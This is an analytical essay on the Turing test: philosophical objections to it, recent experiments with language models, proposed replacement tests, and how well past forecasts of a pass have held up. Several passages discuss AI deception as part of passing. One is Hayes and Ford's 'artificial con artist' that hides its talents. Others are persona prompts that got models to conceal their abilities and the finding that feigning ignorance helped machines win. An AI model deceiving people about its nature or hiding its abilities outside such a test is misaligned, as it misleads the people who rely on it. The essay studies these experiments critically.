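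Block also described a simpler machine that is a greater threat to real tests. People in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people could perhaps pass with a small stock of prepared conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. ELIZA's tricks have not been enough in recent experiments, but the quality of the human foils affects both who wins and what a pass shows.

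### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside send in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to put together answers that a native speaker might have written. The man would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

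Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system. They argue that no single neuron understands English either, and that the understanding might belong to the man, the rules and his notes together. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics say this shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, not that the program he is running doesn't. Rapaport makes a related point that a language model predicting the next word may also be doing something more, just as a writer whose neurons are firing is also writing an essay.

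Other critics have denied that any rule book could produce such good answers. Language models have made this reply harder to defend, at least for short conversations. A model is a set of numerical rules for producing text, and people often cannot tell its answers from a person's.

Even if Searle is right, his argument does little to weaken the bettors' inference, because it is about understanding, and Kurzweil did not claim that passing would prove consciousness. A room that could answer every question as well as an educated Chinese speaker could diagnose illnesses and draft contracts in Chinese, whether or not anything in it understood the language.

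### A test of being human

Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that the test demands much more than intelligence. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail because they don't fly like seagulls. French thought the Turing test similarly requires a machine to think like a human.

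French, a psychologist, proposed questions that would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. People recognize "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread", because experience has linked the two. A judge could measure many such links in a group of volunteers the day before the test, then see which witness's reaction times came closer to theirs. If that seemed unfair, the judge could instead ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. People from the same culture tend to give similar answers, even though no dictionary contains them.

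French called these questions "subcognitive" because they reveal associations below the level of conscious thought. He didn't think any rule could exclude them, since ordinary questions about jokes or poetry depend on the same associations. The questions can also reveal facts about the body. Someone with eyes on their knees would have a different experience of cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers, and a judge could eventually detect this from typed answers. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) repeated that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

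In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Peter Turney (2001) replied with a simple algorithm that answered questions of this kind using statistics from a large collection of text. He concluded that French was mistaken and that a computer without a body can answer them. This was a good reply, because people who share associations also leave traces of them in what they write. Language models learn from far more text than Turney had. French later advised researchers to set the test aside, and in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* he wrote that the amount of data now available was a fundamental change. One of his examples was a recording of 85% of a child's waking life from birth to age three.

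Nobody appears to have tried French's full method on a modern model in a live test, with volunteers' answers for comparison. The bet's judges would be sensible to try it. But a machine that failed because it rated "Flugblogs" too highly would not have shown any lack of intelligence. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* likewise says that passing is good evidence that a system is intelligent, but failing is not good evidence that it isn't.

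### Judges who can be fooled

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), doubted that passing was good evidence either. If judges can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may be intelligent, or the judges may not have asked questions that would reveal the difference. To find out which, someone has to decide what those questions are, and that reopens the dispute about intelligence that Turing wanted to avoid.

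Hayes and Ford also objected that the game rewards deception. To pass, a machine must constantly monitor the impression it makes, hide any inhuman talents, and persuade the judge that a real person is the machine. They called the result "an artificial con artist". In their view, AI would progress by giving up imitation, as aviation had. Inventors copied feathers and flapping wings for centuries, but the Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, stability and control as separate problems.

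Some of their criticisms no longer hold. They thought the game could detect only complete success, not progress towards it, but win rates do measure progress, if only towards seeming human. They also claimed half of humanity would fail, because the judge must call one of the two players a machine. But a person who loses one game may win the next, and equally convincing players would each win about half their games.

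Judges are fallible, but so are examiners and employers, and people still learn something from exams and interviews. Organisers can make a pass more informative by recruiting expert judges, paying them for right answers and including a weak machine as a control. These measures don't fully solve the problem, because experts chosen for their skill at spotting machines may look for signs that have nothing to do with intelligence.

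### What people concluded when models began to pass

Rapaport sorts current opinion by whether people think language models have passed and whether they think passing shows intelligence. Some people think both. Others accept that the models have passed but, in line with Searle's argument, deny that this shows they are intelligent. Still others deny that the models have passed. Bernardo Gonçalves comes close to the first view in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024). He writes that these machines can seem human to ordinary people in conversation, and that their intelligence grows from experience without "preprogramming or special tricks".

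Rapaport thinks the answer depends on the judge. "Credulous" judges, including much of the public, chat with a model and treat it as intelligent. "Incredulous" judges are experts who look for what is missing, and most remain unconvinced. He compares the test to a televised cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish the others love.

However, his incredulous judges depart slightly from Turing's test by comparing the machine with an ideally intelligent human, a standard many ordinary people would fail to meet. Rapaport lists 18 things that intelligence may require, including plans, initiative, a memory of past conversations and a concern for truth. He warns that models may already do some of the things he says they can't, and in at least one case they do. He writes that there is no evidence that models can make plans for themselves to carry out. But in an essay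 published the same month in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Tanmay Gupta described coding agents that take a general specification, search through existing code, run tests and return a working solution.

Rapaport is less concerned with whether a model is "really" intelligent than with whether people trust it too readily. He recalls a Google AI summary that confused two men named David Alan Grier, describing the actor as also a professor of science and technology policy. A person could make that mistake, and so could a model that passed every Turing test.

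In a 2024 article for *Science*, *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts the test in the context of changing ideas about intelligence. Turing had predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport cites her article for the view that educated opinion has not yet changed enough to declare the test passed. Mitchell told *Communications of the ACM* that people had taken the idea of the test "too literally".

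Some people think these changing ideas unfairly raise the standard for machines. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the author remarks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Hayes and Ford point out that Pascal's calculator astonished scholars who thought only people could do arithmetic, and that fast mental calculation still counted as a sign of intellectual talent in Turing's day. But people who stopped treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence were not necessarily being unfair. They had learned that a device could do it without being able to do much else, and people today may be learning something similar about small talk.

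Jones and Bergen suggest that the test directly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. In 1950, a lack of intelligence seemed most likely to give a machine away, so Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Machines have since become very good at these tasks, and judges now look for personality, humour and a natural way of writing. Intelligence may help a machine produce these, but it is no longer enough to pass. Jones and Bergen still count the test as one piece of evidence about intelligence.

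### Imitation and ability

Two results from their experiments strongly support this reading. The first is that the persona prompt, a few lines about slang, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The model had the same knowledge and ability to reason with or without the prompt, so win rates don't measure intelligence.

The other result is that judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. Not knowing an answer can help a witness pass the Turing test, though it would never earn a mark in an exam. These judges may simply have been better judges, so the result doesn't show how much a machine would gain by feigning ignorance. It does show that knowing too much can count against a machine, even though any test of intelligence would reward that knowledge.

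For the same reason, a model's failure without a persona doesn't show low ability. Without one, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can translate, write programs and explain a proof. It failed because it wrote like the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be, and a person who wrote that way might fail too.

The results best support Hayes and Ford, who predicted that a successful machine would have to hide its talents. French was right that a capable machine could fail for not being human enough, though he didn't expect a written description of a young person to make so much difference. The results weaken Gonçalves's claim that the models need no special tricks, at least if a persona counts as one.

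Passing still takes some ability. The same persona instructions helped GPT-4.5 far more than LLaMa, and ELIZA could not have followed them at all. A model playing an ordinary person has to predict what that person would know, find funny or get wrong. Jones said the test may detect a flexible social intelligence, according to Communications of the ACM. He thought it was hard to say whether the test could identify anything more general, partly because people understand human intelligence so poorly.

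So the bettors' inference is weak for the tests that machines have passed, but would be stronger for the test the bettors agreed on. To get through two hours of determined questioning, a machine would need many of the abilities of an ordinary adult, as well as skill at deception.

### Proposed replacements

Some critics want a broader test. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match everything people can do, in perception and movement as well as conversation. He argued that Searle's objection would not apply, because the robot would have to pick out the actual objects its symbols refer to. A robot would still have to resemble a human to pass, and Harnad accepted that no such test could guarantee that a machine has a mind. French thought stronger versions unnecessary because the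 original was already "too hard and too anthropocentric".

Others would stop using imitation as the standard. In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) proposes that a community should decide whether to call a system intelligent, instead of a judge whom the system tries to deceive. In *The next Turing tests* (*Science*, August 2026), Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues want evaluation to rest on "diversity, partnership, and systemicity". The group rejects the question of whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge. These proposals may be better guides for research, but neither offers an obvious pass mark, and a bet needs a result that both sides can recognize.

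Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a more concrete proposal in January 2026, in the same issue of The Batch as Gupta's essay. In his Turing-AGI Test, either a machine or a skilled professional is given a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom, and does several days of work that the judge designs. The judge might train the machine or professional as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls and give them feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

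The best argument for Turing's test is that the judge can set tasks nobody has seen in advance, and Ng kept that feature. He argued that developers tune their models to fixed benchmarks, and that each benchmark covers only a small part of intelligence. But he dropped the requirement that the machine pass as human, because he had seen in the Loebner contests that simulated typing errors could matter more than intelligence. He thought a test should measure useful work instead. A machine could take Ng's test without a persona, work far faster than any person, and admit to being a machine.

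Ng's test would measure whether a machine can learn and do a remote job, which is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI than a few minutes of chat. It leaves out physical work, but it is harder than Turing's test in one respect, because the machine has to match a skilled professional rather than an average person. Ng's outline doesn't specify how many jobs the machine must do or how to compare its work with a human's. A machine that passed as a call-centre operator might be bad at bookkeeping, so a single success would be weak evidence of general ability. The organisers would need judges to set many different jobs, each lasting several days.

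## Did machines pass sooner than forecasters expected?

Machines passed short tests with ordinary judges about 25 years later than Turing forecast in 1950, but well before the date AI experts gave in a 2009 survey. Nobody has recorded a pass on the stricter tests used in the bets and forecasting questions, and most of the dates forecast for those tests have yet to arrive.

### Turing's two dates

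In 1950, Turing forecast that by about 2000 computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ and judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) calls the hardware forecast impressively accurate, because PCs with a billion bits of memory became common around the end of the millennium. The forecast about judges took much longer to come true. In the three-party experiment released in March 2025, judges facing GPT-4.5 with a persona were right only 27% of the time, so Turing was about 25 years too early, or 14 years if the University of Reading's 2014 contest counts.

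In the 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed with no questions barred, which means 2052 at the earliest. In the version of the test that he discussed with Newman and others, a jury makes its judgment "quite a number of times", and the machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

Jones and Bergen's judges could ask anything they liked, and GPT-4.5 had much more than a chance of passing. Taken literally, Turing's 1952 forecast was therefore at least 27 years too late. Judged by the same result, his other forecast was far too optimistic. His defenders could reply that judges can't ask most questions in five minutes, even if the rules allow them all. If he meant a thorough interrogation, the 1952 forecast is still open.

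### How people received Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil's best-known date for a machine passing the test is 2029, but in 1990 he expected it around 2020, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. That source says he had changed the date to 2029 by 2005, but he had already done so by 1999, and he bet on it in 2002. In July 2006 he gave a talk to fellows of AAAI, a society of AI researchers. Its title, recorded in the notes of Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, expressed confidence in AI capable of passing the Turing test within a quarter of a century.

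Many AI researchers were far less confident than Kurzweil. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a poll taken at a conference in the same year as his talk. When asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. This is only indirect evidence about his date, because a machine could pass the Turing test without doing everything a human mind does. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* compared Kurzweil's view with those of other technologists, but it also asked about matching the brain. One of them, Ruchir Puri of IBM Watson, thought machines might lack traits such as empathy for a long time.

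Some doubters did write about the test itself. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray thought that computers were "still a long way from passing" but would do so eventually. French, reviewing the test's first fifty years in 2000, wrote of the "immense difficulties that still lie ahead". By contrast, *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* reported in 2009 that people considered a pass "only a matter of years", although the best program had fooled just three of twelve judges. It is hard to say who was wrong, because none of them gave a date and sixteen years could fit either "a long way" or "a matter of years".

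By 2022, some forecasters were treating Kurzweil as an authority. In a tournament that year, one team listed his prediction among the stronger arguments for expecting advanced AI early.

### The survey that asked about the test

At least one survey asked experts about the Turing test itself. In March 2009, Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the respondents' median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine would have passed the test were 2020, 2040 and 2075.

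If the chance rose steadily between 2020 and 2040, these experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 20% for a pass by 2025. The short-test results therefore came sooner than they thought likely, but not astonishingly soon. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about AI. A broader group might have predicted a later date and been less accurate.

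The survey's forecasts are hard to score because it did not define the test. The researchers encouraged participants who asked about this to think of a one-hour version, since chatbots might be able to game a five-minute one. No published experiment includes an hour of continuous questioning, so forecasts made with that version in mind cannot be checked against a result.

Some of the experts expected the test to be harder than doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize. One said a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend time and money teaching a computer to do this. They may well have been right about the incentives, but passing a short test turned out not to need much spending, because Jones and Bergen got commercial models to hide their abilities with a prompt.

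Most of the other surveys that AI Impacts lists, going back to 1972, asked about human-level AI, not the Turing test. A machine that passes a five-minute chat test therefore does not show that the dates they forecast were too late.

### Forecasts since 2020

Metaculus has much more recent forecasts, for tests that are stricter or are combined with other tasks. The table shows how the median forecasts have changed for the two questions that include other tasks, about "weakly general AI" and "general AI".

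| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| About July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures for early 2020, early 2022 and early 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which suggests that progress in language models explains the shift to earlier dates. Most of that shift had happened a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747, so the first median reflects the views of very few people.

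Since early 2023, the forecast for weakly general AI has moved later. January 2026 passed with the question still open. In July 2025, the median in Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027. Three months later it was October 2027. In June 2026 it was June 2028, but in the next available reading, probably from July, the forecast date was nearly ten months earlier.

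In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* correctly doubted that date, saying it was hard to imagine how this could happen when GPT-5 was unlikely to be out by then and existing chatbots were nowhere near winning a silver medal.

Forecasters whose median was January 2026 thought a later date was just as likely as an earlier one, so a missed median is not a serious failure in itself. The medians of 2050 and 2042 may turn out to be much bigger errors, but only if a system meets all the criteria soon. The question resolves when a system has all four abilities, so these medians are not forecasts of the Turing test alone, and forecasters could have expected a system to pass the conversational part years earlier.

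Other forecasters expected a similar combination to take much longer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier contests. Participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' 90% range began in 2035, so a system that did all this sooner would have surprised most of them. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

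In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that a machine would be able to pass the group's own version of the adversarial test by 2030, a 63% chance by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100.

For the long, informed, adversarial test alone, 175 Metaculus forecasters had a median date of May 10, 2029, in October 2025. They gave a 25% chance of a pass by November 2026 and a 75% chance by October 2033, which implies a little over 50% by the end of 2029. At the same time, the 525 forecasters on the question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), gave an 85% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. Their greater confidence makes sense because the bet's rules do not require expert judges.

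Traders on Manifold have been less confident about the bet. In July 2025 they gave Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning. Two Manifold markets on the same test stood at 52% and 55% that November, and one was at 54% in June 2026.

Manifold's *AGI When?* market showed an expected year of 2046 in May 2026. This is a probability-weighted average, not a median, and it can be misleading. It was once 2031 when traders gave a 62% chance to the years up to 2029. But the market counts all distant years as about 2050, so the average can be 2046 only if traders give a pass by the end of 2030 a chance of 20% or less. (At 20%, the highest possible average is 0.2 × 2030 + 0.8 × 2050 = 2046.) That is hard to reconcile with a 54% chance of passing the bet's test by the end of 2029, because the market's question is modeled on that test, so at least one of these play-money prices must be badly off.

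### The score depends on the version

The table scores the main forecasts twice, once against the five-minute result of 2025 and once against a stricter test.

| Forecast | Date given | On a five-minute test with ordinary judges | On a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | 25 years too early | Not what he forecast |
| Turing, 1952 | 2052 or later | At least 27 years too late | Open |
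| Kurzweil, 1990 | About 2020 | 5 years too early | Too early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2002 | By the end of 2029 | Right, with over four years to spare | Open |
| AGI-09 experts, median | 2040 | 15 years too late | Open |
| Superforecasters, 2022, median | 2060 | Not what they forecast | Open |
| Metaculus on weakly general AI, early 2023 | January 2026 | Not what they forecast | Too early |
| Metaculus on the long, informed, adversarial test, October 2025 | May 2029 | Not what they forecast | Open |

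People who say that machines passed surprisingly early usually mean the middle column. They have a good case against Turing's 1952 remark and the AGI-09 median, but a weaker one against the best-known sceptics. Kapor bet against a pass in two-hour interviews, and French wrote about a rigorous test, so a win in five minutes of chat contradicts neither of them.

Gonçalves's reading gives no clear date for scoring the forecasts, because it doesn't tie passing the test to a particular experiment. He regards Turing's test as a thought experiment about whether a machine could learn to do things that people had thought only humans could do. He declared it passed in 2024, before the three-party results came out, because language models had shown that such learning is possible.

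### Did critics raise the standard afterwards?

In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two advanced models had convinced people they were human. Critics who respond that the conversations were too short or the judges too inexperienced may be accused of raising the standard after machines had met the old one.

The dates mostly clear critics of raising the standard after the fact, since people had asked for two hours and expert judges before any language model did well. Kurzweil, who was betting on the machines, published the two-hour rule in April 2002. The organisers of the AGI-09 survey distrusted five-minute tests in 2009. Barnett's requirement for expert judges dates from July 19, 2022, more than two and a half years before the GPT-4.5 result.

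Critics can fairly apply those standards, including expert judges, but Turing didn't set them. Gonçalves thinks Turing chose ordinary judges as a half-serious challenge to people who were sure of human superiority.

The pass mark has changed over time. In 1999 Gray wrote that a computer passes if it fools the judge 30% of the time. When Eugene Goostman reached 33%, many critics rejected that mark, and experimenters now generally use 50%. There were already grounds for a higher mark, although it looks as if the standard rose as soon as a machine met it. Turing had offered the 30% only as a forecast, and the Kurzweil–Kapor rules had required a machine to fool two of three judges since 2002.

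Some demands did come after the results. Rahimov and colleagues proposed adding voice and video in 2025. Communications of the ACM reported that computer scientists, philosophers and others at a meeting in London that October agreed to retire the test because people are too easily fooled. In August 2026, a group proposed in *Science* to stop asking whether machines can imitate people.

The timing does not make these proposals wrong. Weizenbaum's work on ELIZA suggested in the 1960s that people's reactions to a talking machine depend partly on their own assumptions. In 1995, Hayes and Ford criticised the Turing test for relying on fallible judges. CHIA says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Someone who never thought it measured intelligence can accept that a machine has passed a short version and remain unimpressed.

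The charge is fair only against people who accepted a particular test beforehand and rejected it once a machine had passed. Of the people discussed here, Kurzweil has most clearly changed his mind, as he now thinks the test matters much less than AGI. But he expected machines to pass, so he is unlikely to have been trying to deny them credit.

### A milestone that nobody tests

Nobody seems to have run the strict tests, so the lack of passes doesn't show that machines have improved more slowly than forecasters expected. The most extreme case is Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, where the median forecast was July 2031 even though nobody was left to award the medal.

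The missed date for weakly general AI is ambiguous for the same reason. The forecast may have failed because no system had all four abilities by January 2026, or because nobody tried to show that one did. The last Loebner contest with human foils gave judges 25 minutes for two witnesses, not much longer than the 15-minute games in which judges preferred GPT-5 to a real person.

The date of the first recorded pass can also make progress look slower or faster than it was. A machine may have been able to pass long before anyone tested one. Researchers who tried only GPT-4's worst prompt would have concluded that the milestone was years away. A lax test makes progress look faster, as happened with Eugene Goostman in 2014.

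Changes in the forecasts are a better sign of surprise than the date of a pass. Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for weakly general AI about 14 years earlier during 2022, without any notable Turing test result. Three or four months after the GPT-4.5 result, the median was over a year later than it had been in early 2023. These forecasts are too far apart in time to isolate the experiment's effect, but language models in general seem to have surprised forecasters much more than their success in the test did.

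Even a surprising result on the test might be weak evidence about AI's wider effects. A reader of Samotsvety's forecast pointed out that an AI that passed might still be too expensive to replace human workers. And if the Long Now Foundation holds its session in 2029 and a computer passes, Kurzweil will be recorded as right almost to the year, even if a model from 2026 could have passed.
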